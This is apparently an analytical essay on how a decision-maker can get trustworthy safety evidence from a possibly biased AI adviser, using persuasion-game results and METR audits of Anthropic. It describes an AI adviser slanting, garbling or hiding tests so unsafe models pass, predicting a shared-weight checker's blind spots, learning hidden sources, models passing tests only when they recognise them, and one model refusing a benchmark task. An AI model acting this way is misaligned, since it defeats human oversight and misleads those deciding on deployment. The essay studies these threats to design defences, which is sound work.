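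The decision-maker prefers more extreme decisions than the adviser does. If she knew the state, she would choose −2 or 2, while the adviser would want her to choose −1 or 1. Each player's loss is the square of the distance between the decision and that player's ideal.

If the decision-maker can't investigate, the adviser runs a test that gives the wrong result one time in eight. When she is seven-eighths sure that the model is untrustworthy, restricting it and shutting it down are equally good for her, and we assume that she restricts it. If she were any surer, she would shut it down, so the adviser doesn't run a more accurate test.

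Suppose she can now investigate. At seven-eighths, she is indifferent between two decisions, so further evidence is most valuable to her there. To stop her from investigating, the adviser has to move her belief away from that point. Making her surer would lead her to shut the model down, which the adviser doesn't want, so it makes her less sure. In the running example, by contrast, the adviser prevented an investigation by giving her more evidence, because greater certainty that a model was safe led to the decision it wanted.

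| Her cost of investigating (λ) | How often the adviser's test points the wrong way | Her payoff | Adviser's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation possible | 12.5% | −2.00 | −0.50 |
| 15 | 15.6% | −2.25 | −0.62 |
| 6 | 20.8% | −2.67 | −0.83 |
| 5.9 | 0% | 0 | −1.00 |

At a λ of 15, she wouldn't investigate if she had only her prior to go on, yet having the option still leaves her 0.25 worse off. Her loss grows as investigating becomes easier, until λ falls just below 6. At that point, no test can keep her at a moderate decision without further research, so the adviser reveals everything so that she at least goes to the right extreme.

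If the decision-maker instead prefers moderate steps and the adviser prefers drastic ones, the adviser reveals everything, whatever the cost of gathering information. It can't talk her into a drastic step, so it helps her avoid mistakes instead.

Matysková and Montes note that two states and three decisions are enough for such a reversal, even when the adviser's preference is state-independent. Many safety decisions have at least three options, such as releasing a model, restricting it or holding it back. An AI adviser that dislikes shutdowns but tolerates restrictions would fit the conservative role. A modest budget for independent research could then be worse than none, and a large one much better than either. The turning point is hard to know in advance because it depends on both sides' preferences.

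### Checks of fixed accuracy

Many real checks are offered only in a fixed form. For example, an outside laboratory may offer a standard test for a set fee, which the decision-maker can only accept or decline. In such cases, a cheaper check can hurt her even with two states and two decisions.

Suppose her only option is a check that is right 80% of the time. By the method that Matysková and Montes use for this kind of check, the running example gives these results:

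| Cost of the check | What the adviser does | Accuracy | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | relies on her check | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | relies on her check | 0.795 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | brings the posterior to 0.7, so she doesn't check | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| 0.2 | brings the posterior to 0.6, so she doesn't check | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 or more | runs its old test | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The decision-maker does better when her check costs 0.1 than when it is free. If it is free, the adviser knows she will use it even on a model that is probably unsafe, so it leaves most models at a 0.2 posterior probability of being safe. That is just high enough that she will deploy a model if it passes her check. The check mistakenly passes one unsafe model in five, and she deploys those too. If the check costs 0.1, she won't use it on such doubtful models, so the adviser has to provide stronger evidence that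 they are safe.

Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, trace the problem to certifiers who can't commit to how much information they will gather. A certifier may even prefer to be limited to a more expensive or less accurate test. An earlier version, Bizzotto, Rudiger and Vigier (2019), suggests committing to a simple rule about when to test as a less wasteful remedy.

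One such rule raises the decision-maker's accuracy from 0.80 to 0.925 in the running example. She keeps her free check but refuses to use it on any model that the adviser's evidence leaves more likely unsafe than safe. The adviser can then no longer rely on such models passing her check by luck. Its best reply is to bring the posterior probability that a model is safe to 0.8, where she would deploy the model even if it failed her check. But she has to keep to the rule when the adviser tests it, and she will be tempted to use her free check on a model with a 0.4 probability of being safe.

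The decision-maker's best test may also be one that she has deliberately made noisier. *Optimal Testing in Disclosure Games* (Lichtig and Mass, 2024) studies an adviser that sees which test she has chosen and then decides whether to disclose what it knows. The most informative test would have no randomness, but the best one for her includes some because the randomness affects what the adviser discloses.

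The timing of the investigation also matters. In *Interim Information Acquisition in Bayesian Persuasion*, Miyahara and Tsujita study a decision-maker who must choose whether to investigate after she sees the adviser's experiment but before she sees its result. They find that a lower cost or a more precise investigation can leave either side worse off. Even a perfect investigation is a weaker threat under this timing. In the running example, a cost of 0.1 gives an accuracy of 0.90 instead of 0.967, and at a cost of 0.3 the threat has no effect. She does better to wait for the result, because she can then threaten to investigate only passes, which are the only results she needs to doubt.

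### Sources the adviser doesn't know about

So far, the adviser has known what the decision-maker could find out. Suppose instead that she has a private test that the adviser doesn't know about, and it is right 80% of the time. The adviser runs its old test, which passes three safe and three unsafe models out of ten. She deploys only the models that also pass her private test, and her accuracy is 0.88. If the adviser knew about the private test, it would treat that test like the free check above, and her accuracy would be 0.80.

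A hidden source may not stay secret, because an adviser can learn about it by watching what the decision-maker does. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) presents a method in which the adviser varies the strength of its evidence and looks for points at which her behavior jumps. In the running example, she never deploys when the adviser's evidence leaves her belief below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.8, she deploys only if her private test agrees, and from 0.8 upwards she always deploys. An adviser that finds those two jumps can work out that her test is right 80% of the time.

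Vurankaya and Topcu prove that over T decisions, the adviser's total loss from not knowing the decision-maker's source grows no faster than about T^(3/4). Its average loss per decision therefore shrinks, but slowly, since by this bound halving it takes sixteen times as many decisions. A developer that decides on a few major releases a year gives the adviser little chance to learn its source, but one that uses an AI adviser to screen thousands of experiments gives it much more. The result assumes that the source never changes, that the adviser learns the true state after each decision, and that it knows the decision-maker's prior and payoffs. The decision-maker could easily break the first assumption by changing sources from time to time.

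### Separate teams and AI checkers

A developer could ask a second team to replicate the adviser's work. Repeating the same experiment guards against false reporting and careless mistakes, but not against a slanted choice of test. The conversation test will miss the same three saboteurs each time, so accuracy stays at 0.70. To help in the running example, the second team has to start from the question ("is this model safe?") and design its own tests, preferably before it sees the adviser's. That takes far longer than repeating the experiment, which is a reason to keep it for results that are important but not quite convincing.

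Other AI models are much cheaper checkers, since they can read logs, write new scenarios and run them overnight. But they may make the same errors as the adviser, especially if they share its weights or much of its training data.

The useful measure of a checker is how many unsafe models it catches among those that the adviser's test has passed. In the group of ten, the adviser's conversation test passes the three safe models and the three saboteurs. Checker A detects all four deceivers but no saboteurs, while checker B detects all three saboteurs but no deceivers. A would catch more models than B in a trial on all seven unsafe models, but it adds nothing to the adviser's test, which already fails the deceivers. Adding A therefore leaves accuracy at 0.70, while adding B raises it to 1.00.

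The same arithmetic applies to partial overlap. Suppose a checker passes every safe model. If its errors are unrelated to the adviser's, it catches 80% of the unsafe models that get past the adviser, and accuracy is 0.94. If it shares the adviser's blind spot for half of those models, it catches none of that half and 80% of the rest, and accuracy is 0.82. If it shares the blind spot for all of them, accuracy is back to 0.70.

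Adding more checkers doesn't help if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose five checkers each miss an unsafe model one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about three times in ten thousand, but if they are copies of one model and make the same mistakes, all five will miss it one time in five. A decision-maker who mistakes the copies for independent checkers will be far too confident, and she may deploy models she would have held back without any checker.

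The threat of an investigation is also weaker when the adviser and the checker share weights. An adviser that can predict what the checker will miss can design its experiment so that the unsafe models it passes are ones the checker would pass too. An investigation would then not expose the adviser, however easy it is to run. A checker from a different maker is harder to predict, but a developer may be reluctant to give a rival's model access to its own unreleased model. The rival's model may also be less capable, and the relative strength of the two models affects how often the checker notices anything. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, observed this when it had one model watch for hidden side tasks in another's work.

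Before relying on a checker, a developer can measure how often it misses the same faults as the adviser's tests. The developer can plant known faults in some test models, let the adviser design tests for those models, then count how many faults the tests miss and how many of those the checker finds. The result would cover only the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant, so people who didn't consult the adviser should choose the faults.

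### What outside evaluators can see

Outside evaluators don't share the adviser's training, and they have less to gain from a release than the developer does. Their value depends on what they can access. The most limited kind of review covers only the developer's own report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) did this kind of review for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

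A review of this kind adds no new test results, but it can correct a reader's view of the existing ones. METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR considered the report's cited survey on model use weak evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. In the running example, trusting the adviser's test too much could cut the decision-maker's accuracy to 0.40. A reviewer who tells her the test's true miss rate brings her back to 0.70 without running any tests. To get above 0.70, she needs evidence not selected by the adviser.

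METR had much more access for its next assessment, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

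The access changed what outsiders could learn. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording fitted the central estimate, but it would have fitted a factor of 1.2 equally well. Merging such different results into one description is a form of garbling, which no reader of the public report could have undone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those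 models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

This case involves a company describing its own progress rather than an AI adviser choosing tests, but it shows that an investigator with access to the underlying data can find something that a careful reader of a truthful report can't. The investigation took roughly half a year of one person's work, plus the time of the Anthropic staff who helped. That is practical for a yearly risk report, but too slow for every decision in a research program.

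Anthropic also controlled what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative for its conclusions. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

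The redactions matter little to decision-makers inside Anthropic, who can see the evidence anyway. A government or a member of the public sees METR's verdict but must take most of the supporting evidence on trust. These readers could treat the redactions as bad news if only an adviser with something to hide would stay silent, but a developer also has a commercial reason to redact harmless secrets.

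In theory, a decision-maker can benefit from an evaluator who sees more than they pass on. *Bayesian Elicitation* (Whitmeyer, 2020) describes an executive who wants to close a branch if it isn't viable. The branch is viable with a probability of two-thirds. Its manager knows whether it is viable and wants it to stay open, and would normally buy new equipment only if it were viable. If the executive can see his purchases, he buys equipment either way, so she learns nothing and is right two times in three. Suppose she instead sees only an auditor's summary, which reports "bad" half of the time when the manager doesn't buy and "fine" otherwise. The manager then has no reason to pretend, and she is right five times in six. By analogy, a developer may show an evaluator more if it knows that the evaluator won't publish everything. However, the executive chose how much the auditor would hide, whereas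 Anthropic itself chose what to redact.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects more broadly that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. There are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment benchmarks may only mean that the models learned in training to game the benchmarks. She argues that safety standards can't develop if they have to rest on opaque judgment. Her objection counts against the most favorable figures in this section, which assume a perfect investigation. An auditor with immature methods is more like the check that is right 80% of the time, though the auditor's actual accuracy is unknown. But her objection gives little reason to do without outsiders, because the developer's own tests rest on the same immature science.

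Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have promised the White House that by the end of 2026 each will have its own team and an outside auditor watching over the safety of its models, according to Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

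How much auditors add will depend on their terms. A company that hires its own auditor resembles the plants in Gujarat, whose auditors reported what their clients wanted. An auditor that follows a fixed checklist provides a check of fixed accuracy, and a company or an AI adviser that knows the checklist can leave doubtful models for the auditor to pass. The threat of an investigation is strongest when the auditor can wait for the developer's results, choose its own tests in response, and begin without weeks of negotiation over access. In the running example, if such terms cut the cost of a thorough investigation from 0.3 to 0.1, accuracy rises from 0.871 to 0.967, even when the auditor never has to investigate.

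## Limiting which experiments the adviser may run

A developer could give its AI adviser a list of approved experiments, much as courts limit which evidence prosecutors may present and regulators often specify the test that a manufacturer has to use. Unlike an investigation, a list takes little work when the developer makes a decision, because the developer has done most of it in advance.

### The case for an approved list

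Testers seldom know how often a test misses unsafe models, because measuring the miss rate can take dozens of models known to be unsafe. A developer could not measure it for every experiment an adviser proposes, but might do so once for a few tests that it will use for years. Limiting the adviser to a list of such tests also stops it from tailoring an experiment to the models at hand.

Suppose the adviser in the running example may either run one approved test exactly as written or run nothing. Requiring a test would remove the second option. Each test is equally accurate for safe and unsafe models.

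| Tests on the list, by how often they are right | Test the adviser runs | Models deployed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 30% | 1.00 |
| 100%, 90% | 90% | 34% | 0.90 |
| 100%, 90%, 80% | 80% | 38% | 0.80 |
| 100%, 90%, 80%, 70% | 70% | 42% | 0.70 |
| 100%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% | 70% | 42% | 0.70 |

If the list contains only the perfect test, the adviser runs it, because it would rather have three models in ten deployed than none. Adding a weaker test lets the adviser get more models deployed, unless the test is too weak to persuade the decision-maker. A short list of strong tests is therefore better for the decision-maker than a long list.

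Neither a conversation test nor a long-task test is enough by itself, so the developer should list the two as a single entry that the adviser must run in full.

These figures assume that the adviser runs the test as written. It might instead drop tasks, test an early snapshot, or merge detailed scores into a coarse grade. If the decision-maker knows about these changes, nothing in the report is false, but each change garbles the approved test. The list then only caps how informative an experiment may be. A cap set at the perfect test leaves accuracy at 0.70, because the adviser can garble that test into the experiment it would have chosen anyway. A developer that relies on a list should therefore run the tests itself or check the logs against the written procedure.

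### What a cap can do

If the adviser can garble whatever the developer approves, a cap can only take information away. Ichihashi (2019), in *Limiting Sender’s Information in Bayesian Persuasion*, shows that this can still help the decision-maker, but only against some advisers. He gives two examples, each with three equally likely states. In AI terms, a model might be safe, flawed or dangerous. Holding it back is worth 0 to everyone, and deploying it is worth the following:

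| State of the model | Decision-maker | Adviser that disagrees about flawed models only | Adviser that always wants deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Without a cap, the adviser that disagrees with the decision-maker only about flawed models runs an experiment that reveals whether a model is dangerous and nothing else. Half of the remaining models are safe, so she is just willing to deploy them. Her average payoff is 0, the same as if she had ignored the adviser.

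Suppose she allows only experiments that test whether a model is safe. The adviser can no longer separate flawed models from dangerous ones. If it passes some unsafe models along with the safe ones, half of the extra models deployed will be dangerous, and it dislikes deploying those as much as it likes deploying flawed ones. It gains nothing by passing unsafe models, so it may as well reveal which models are safe. (If dangerous models were slightly more common than flawed ones, it would strictly prefer to.) Her payoff rises from 0 to 1/3, which is as much as she could get with full information.

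The same cap does not help against the adviser that always wants deployment. That adviser is as willing to pass flawed models as dangerous ones, and it adds them until only half of the models that pass are safe. The decision-maker's payoff is 0 with or without the cap.

Ichihashi proves that no cap helps against such an adviser when there are two possible decisions. Suppose that under some cap the adviser chose an experiment whose result left the decision-maker better off than if she had ignored it. She would then hold back after a fail and strictly prefer to deploy after a pass. If the adviser relabeled a small enough share of the fails as passes, she would still deploy after a pass, so the adviser would get more deployments. Relabeling is a form of garbling, which a cap can't prevent, so the adviser would not have chosen the original experiment. In the running example, accuracy therefore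 stays at 0.70 under every cap.

Caps also fail whenever there are only two states, regardless of the number of decisions or what the adviser wants. With two states, any experiment that the adviser would run without garbling is no more informative than the one it would choose freely, so a cap can only make things worse. Ichihashi's proof assumes that the adviser has a single best experiment. But safety research seldom has only two states.

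A cap can also help when the adviser is partially aligned. Suppose a model's value to the decision-maker is equally likely to be anything from −3 to 2, and the adviser values each deployment at 2 more than she does. Without a cap, the adviser passes every model above −2, which is 80% of them. Those models average 0, so she gains nothing. The best cap allows the adviser to reveal only whether a model is above or below −1. Models below −1 average −2, so they are worth 0 on average to the adviser, and it has no reason to pass them too. The decision-maker then deploys the 60% of models above −1 and gets a payoff of 0.3, compared with 0.4 under full information.

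Ichihashi shows how to find such a cap. When there are two possible decisions and a cap can help her, the best cap is the experiment she would choose if the roles were reversed and she were trying to persuade the adviser. But she has to know the adviser's bias fairly precisely. If its bias were 2.1 instead of 2, the models below −1 would be worth 0.1 each to it, so it would pass as many of them as it could, and her payoff would fall back to 0.

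### When the adviser can't predict her standard

Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser (2026), in *Delegated Information Provision*, find that a cap can work even against an adviser that always wants deployment, if the adviser doesn't know how much evidence will satisfy the decision-maker. In their setup, applied to AI deployment, each AI model has a true safety score between 0 and 1, and the decision-maker has a private standard on the same scale. Deploying is worth the score minus her standard, so she deploys if the expected score is at least as high as her standard.

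The adviser knows only how likely each standard is. In the paper's worked example, every score is equally likely, while standards cluster around 0.5 and become rarer toward 0 and 1. The adviser's chance of a deployment is about 16% if the expected score is 0.25, 50% if it is 0.5 and 84% if it is 0.75. This chance follows an S-shaped curve as the expected score rises. The adviser gains by separating better models from worse ones where the curve steepens, and by averaging models together where it flattens out.

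Without a cap, the adviser therefore reveals the exact score of every model below 0.25 and merges all the others into one group, which economists call upper censorship. Bilotta and colleagues show that the best cap leads to "double censorship," in which the adviser also merges a second group of models just below the top group. The table compares the adviser's choices under no cap, a slight cap, and the best cap.

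| True score | Adviser's free choice | Slight cap | Best cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.19 | exact score | exact score | "fail" (average 0.17) |
| 0.19 to 0.25 | exact score | "middle" (average 0.23) | "fail" |
| 0.25 to 0.27 | "high" (average 0.625) | "middle" | "fail" |
| 0.27 to 0.33 | "high" | "high" (average 0.635) | "fail" |
| 0.33 to 1 | "high" | "high" | "pass" (average 0.67) |
| Decision-maker's payoff | 0.1268 | 0.1287 | 0.1331 |

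With full information her payoff would be 0.15, so the best cap closes about 27% of the gap between that and her payoff when the adviser chooses freely. The best cap in this example is a pass-fail test with the pass mark at one third.

The slight cap shows why this works. It prevents the adviser from distinguishing between models that score from 0.19 to 0.27. Without the cap, the adviser would put the models above 0.25 in the top group. Under the cap, it can do this only by also including the models between 0.19 and 0.25, and the whole band averages 0.23, which is too low to be worth adding. The adviser therefore leaves the band out, which raises the top group's average.

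The decision-maker no longer knows the exact scores of models within the band, but those scores are so similar that she loses only about 0.00002. She gains about 0.00199 from the better top group, because a "high" result is now more informative about nearly three quarters of all models. As the band narrows, the loss shrinks much faster than the gain. Bilotta and colleagues use this difference to prove that, under their baseline assumptions, some cap is always strictly better than free choice.

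The cap has to be neither more nor less informative than the adviser's free choice. If it is more informative, the adviser garbles it back to what it wanted, and if it is less informative, the decision-maker loses information. The pass-fail test meets this condition because it can distinguish a score of 0.3 from 0.5, which the adviser's free choice would hide, but can't distinguish 0.1 from 0.2, which the free choice would reveal.

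A badly chosen cap can leave her worse off than no cap. Suppose she forbids the adviser to distinguish between models that score below 0.5. It responds by mixing a third of them into the top group, and her payoff falls to 0.116, below the 0.127 she would get without a cap. To choose a good cap, she needs a good idea of how the scores are distributed and of what the adviser believes about her standard.

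The result also has limits that no choice of cap can overcome:

- If the adviser knows her standard, Ichihashi's proof applies and no cap helps. An adviser that has watched her make many decisions may have worked it out.
- If models are simply safe or unsafe, his two-state result applies, even if her standard is private.
- If the average model already looks good enough, the adviser prefers to reveal nothing, and it can do that under any cap.
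- If the adviser's payoff peaks at two different beliefs (an M-shaped curve) and scores vary widely enough, its free choice has just two results, one at each peak. Any cap would push the results closer together, which makes them less informative.

A developer could impose such a cap by limiting the data the adviser sees. Bilotta and colleagues apply their theory to shopping platforms, where a privacy rule can stop a recommendation algorithm from using some details about customers. Even customers who don't care about privacy then get better advice. The platform's managers also benefit, as long as they put some weight on customers' interests as well as on sales. An AI developer is in a similar position if it wants to release models but also cares whether they are safe.

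### Running approved tests in sequence

So far we have assumed that the adviser runs only one experiment. If it may run several approved tests in a row, a list of approved tests restricts it less than it seems to. Suppose the list contains a strict test and a quick screen. Both pass every safe model, but the strict test passes 1 in 7 unsafe models and the screen passes 65% of them. The screen looks harmless because, after a model passes it, the posterior probability of being safe is only 0.40, which is too low for the decision-maker to deploy the model.

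If the adviser may run only one test, it runs the strict one, and accuracy is 0.90. If it may run several, it runs the screen twice. As long as the errors in the two runs are independent, a model that passes both times has a posterior just above 0.5, so she deploys it. Accuracy falls to 0.70, even though she sees both results and reads them correctly.

Ni, Shen and Tang (2023), in *Sequential Persuasion Using Limited Experiments*, work out how much an adviser can achieve in this way. After each result, it chooses its next experiment from those it may run. They find that it can do as well as an adviser with no restrictions if it can steer the decision-maker's belief, one approved experiment at a time, until it reaches one of the beliefs that an unrestricted adviser would aim for. It must never get stuck at any other belief along the way. (They assume that each experiment removes at least some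 minimum amount of uncertainty.)

In the running example, the adviser's best experiment would move the decision-maker's belief to either 0 or 0.5. Suppose one approved experiment moves the belief from 0.3 to either 0.5 or 0.1, with equal probability. Another moves it from 0.1 to 0.3 one time in three and to 0 otherwise. Neither experiment alone achieves the adviser's best result. But if the adviser alternates between them until the belief reaches 0 or 0.5, the belief ends at 0.5 in 60% of cases, the same as if the adviser could design any experiment.

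An adviser limited to a single approved test can still influence the decision by choosing when to stop testing. In *A Theory of Influence* (Brocas and Carrillo, 2005), the adviser has only this choice, and everyone sees each result as it arrives. The paper's analogy is the chair of a hiring committee, who can call a vote when the discussion is going well or ask for another reference letter when it isn't.

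If the adviser stops when the belief reaches a lower level L or an upper level H, the probability of reaching H first is (p − L)/(H − L), where p is the prior. In the running example, the adviser stops at 0.5 or when the model is almost certainly unsafe, so the probability of deployment is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. As long as each run moves the belief only a little, a more accurate test reaches one of the two levels faster without changing these probabilities.

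For example, a single run of a test that is right 55% of the time would never persuade the decision-maker to deploy. With unlimited runs, the adviser gets 56% of models deployed, and accuracy is 0.74. If the test is right only 51% of the time, the adviser gets 59% deployed, and accuracy falls to 0.71.

Repeating a test isn't always bad for the developer. If the only approved test is right 80% of the time, allowing unlimited runs raises accuracy from 80% to 82.5%, because safe models that failed by bad luck get another chance. Repetition is mainly dangerous with weak tests that seem too uninformative to matter. The developer can address this by approving whole test plans, including the number of runs, instead of individual tests.

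A developer could also take away the adviser's control over when testing stops. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) discusses a model by Henry and Ottaviani in which this control determines who gains. If the side supplying the evidence decides when to stop, it stops as soon as the other side is barely willing to approve. If the supplier can't stop without abandoning its project, the other side, such as a drug regulator, can make it continue until she has the evidence she wants. A developer could similarly rule that ending the tests early counts as withdrawing the AI model.

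### Preparing for a published test

A fixed test also loses value if people can prepare for it. Europe's official emissions test for new car models is a well-documented example. Until 2017, it was a laboratory cycle of about 20 minutes, and carmakers knew every acceleration in advance. They could legally improve their results by taping over gaps in the bodywork or pumping up the tires.

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated that in 2001 new cars emitted about 8% more carbon dioxide on the road than in the official test, and in 2017 they emitted 39% more. Over that period, the average emissions of new cars fell by about 30% in the official test but only about 10% on the road.

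The gap was much larger for nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs. In 2014 the same group found that modern diesel cars on the road emitted on average about seven times the European limit. The next year, Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognize a laboratory test and reduce emissions during it.

The European Union responded by adding a road test, which applied to new models from September 2017. A car carries portable instruments for 90 to 120 minutes through city, country and motorway traffic. The rules set the general conditions but not the exact route, so a carmaker can't tune the engine to a known sequence of speeds. Because the route varied, results were less repeatable, and regulators loosened the limit to compensate. The laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars was 80 milligrams per kilometer. The road limit was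 2.1 times that at first (168 milligrams), and 1.43 times from 2020 for new models (about 114 milligrams).

Europe replaced its old laboratory test for carbon dioxide with a longer and more realistic one. The gap between laboratory and road emissions shrank, but the European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still emitted about 20% more on the road than in the new test.

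An approved list of safety tests could become less reliable in the same way. Developers may train models on tasks that resemble the listed tests, and a model that recognizes a listed test may behave well only during the test. Suppose a test was perfect when the developer approved it, but all seven unsafe models in the running example have since learned to pass. If the decision-maker still trusts the test, she deploys every model and is right 30% of the time. Without the test, she could have rejected every model and been right 70% of the time.

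The car case suggests publishing the kind of test and the standard a model has to meet, but not the tasks themselves. It also suggests measuring how much less reliable the tests become over time. The research group detected the growing gap by comparing the official results with data from ordinary driving. A developer could likewise compare results on the listed tests with results on fresh tasks, or with records of how its models behave in real use, and replace a test when the two diverge.

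### Who writes the list

A decision-maker who knows less than the adviser about how models fail may leave the most useful test off the list. This does more harm than requiring the wrong test, because a list also prevents the adviser from adding a better one. If the list contains only conversation tests, accuracy is 0.70 even with a well-meaning adviser that knows about sabotage on long tasks.

She could list the properties a test must have instead of naming tests. For example, she could require that a test include a minimum number of tasks, run on the final version of the model and have a measured miss rate. The adviser would then look for tests that qualify. *A Model of Delegated Project Choice* (Armstrong and Vickers, 2010) analyzes a similar arrangement, in which a principal decides which projects to permit and an agent picks one. The principal can check the project the agent picks but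 doesn't know what else was available.

That last point is also a problem for the decision-maker, because the adviser can hide its best experiments. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) studies what she should promise when only the adviser knows which experiments are possible. The adviser can hide experiments but can't invent them, and once it discloses one, she can tell exactly how informative it is.

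Suppose that in the running example the adviser has a test that is right 80% of the time and may also have a perfect one. If the decision-maker simply acts on her posterior, she deploys 38% of models after the weaker test and 30% after the perfect one. The adviser therefore never mentions the perfect test, and accuracy is 0.80. She can change this by setting a quota, so that the rate of deployment is the same in both cases:

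| Her promise | Accuracy if the adviser has the perfect test | Accuracy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act on the posterior | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Deploy 38% after either test | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Deploy 30% after either test | 1.00 | 0.78 |

The adviser now loses nothing by disclosing the perfect test, and we assume it does. Promising to deploy 30% is better if she thinks the chance that the perfect test exists is above about 21%. Gan and Li show that her best rule always has this general form when more capable advisers can run every experiment that less capable ones can, plus some others. Over any range of abilities, she either treats the adviser as if she knew what it could do or gives it no extra reward for disclosing more.

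The assumption that she can judge a disclosed test at once is optimistic for safety research. A new test for sabotage might need months of trials on models with known faults before anyone knows its miss rate, and it stays off the list until then. If new kinds of fault appear faster than the developer can validate tests for them, the list will always be out of date.

A developer could let the adviser explore freely and apply the list of approved tests only to the evidence that counts toward a release. The list then wouldn't slow exploration, and people could add a promising test once they had validated it. But the adviser would also learn from exploring which approved tests an unsafe model is likely to pass. If it can choose among the tests on the list, it will choose one of those, so this compromise works only if the adviser has to run the whole list.

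## The case for letting the adviser design the experiments

An adviser that can predict which tests an unsafe model would pass can also predict which tests it would fail. If a developer restricts the adviser to keep it from misusing this ability, the developer also loses the ability's benefits.

Suppose the seven unsafe models in the running example all have the same fault, one of ten possible faults. Each fault has its own test, which takes a day and detects only that fault. A well-meaning adviser that has worked with the models for months knows what to look for, so it runs the right test first, and accuracy is 1.00 after one day. A decision-maker without that knowledge who picked one test at random would find the fault only one time in ten, for an average accuracy of 0.73. If she kept testing until she found the fault, she would need five and a half days on average. With a hundred possible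 faults, she would need about fifty.

A decision-maker doesn't have to trust the adviser very much to be better off relying on it. Suppose a well-meaning adviser would bring her accuracy to 100% and a biased one would hold it at 70%. If her alternative is to use only her own test, which is right 80% of the time, she should let the adviser design the experiment whenever she thinks the chance that it is well-meaning is above one in three. If she would also misread a biased adviser's test badly enough to bring her accuracy down to 40%, that chance has to be above two in three.

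Most defenses don't go as far as replacing the adviser's experiments with the decision-maker's own, but each still takes time, uses computing power or gives up useful results. How much the decision-maker loses depends on how good AI systems are at choosing experiments.

### How well AI systems choose experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight open-ended research tasks, such as choosing training data, fine-tuning models and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that future models can't train on them, but they published a similar task that they did not use. That task is to select the best 500 million tokens (short pieces of text) of training data from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages.

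The person or model under evaluation describes each experiment in words instead of writing code. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, carries out the experiment on a single H100 (a powerful AI chip) and reports the results. The person or model then decides what to try next. The coding agent isn't told whether it is working for a human or a model. A run ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. Since everyone uses the same coding agent, differences in the final score should come mainly from how well the person or model chooses and interprets experiments.

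Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading up on the field beforehand, and did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for comparison.

The main measure is the compute multiplier. If the best expert needs 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reaches in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, at 2.3.

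| Who chose the experiments | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Final score (0 = naive attempt, 1 = best expert) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Best human expert on each task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

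Opus 5.5 also cost much less, averaging $282 per run compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. It refused one of the eight tasks, so its result comes from the other seven, but scoring everyone on those seven barely changes the comparison.

The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0 months), compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months over the whole period. So far, the best models mostly reach an expert's result sooner and don't get far beyond it, which is still useful to a developer with a deadline.

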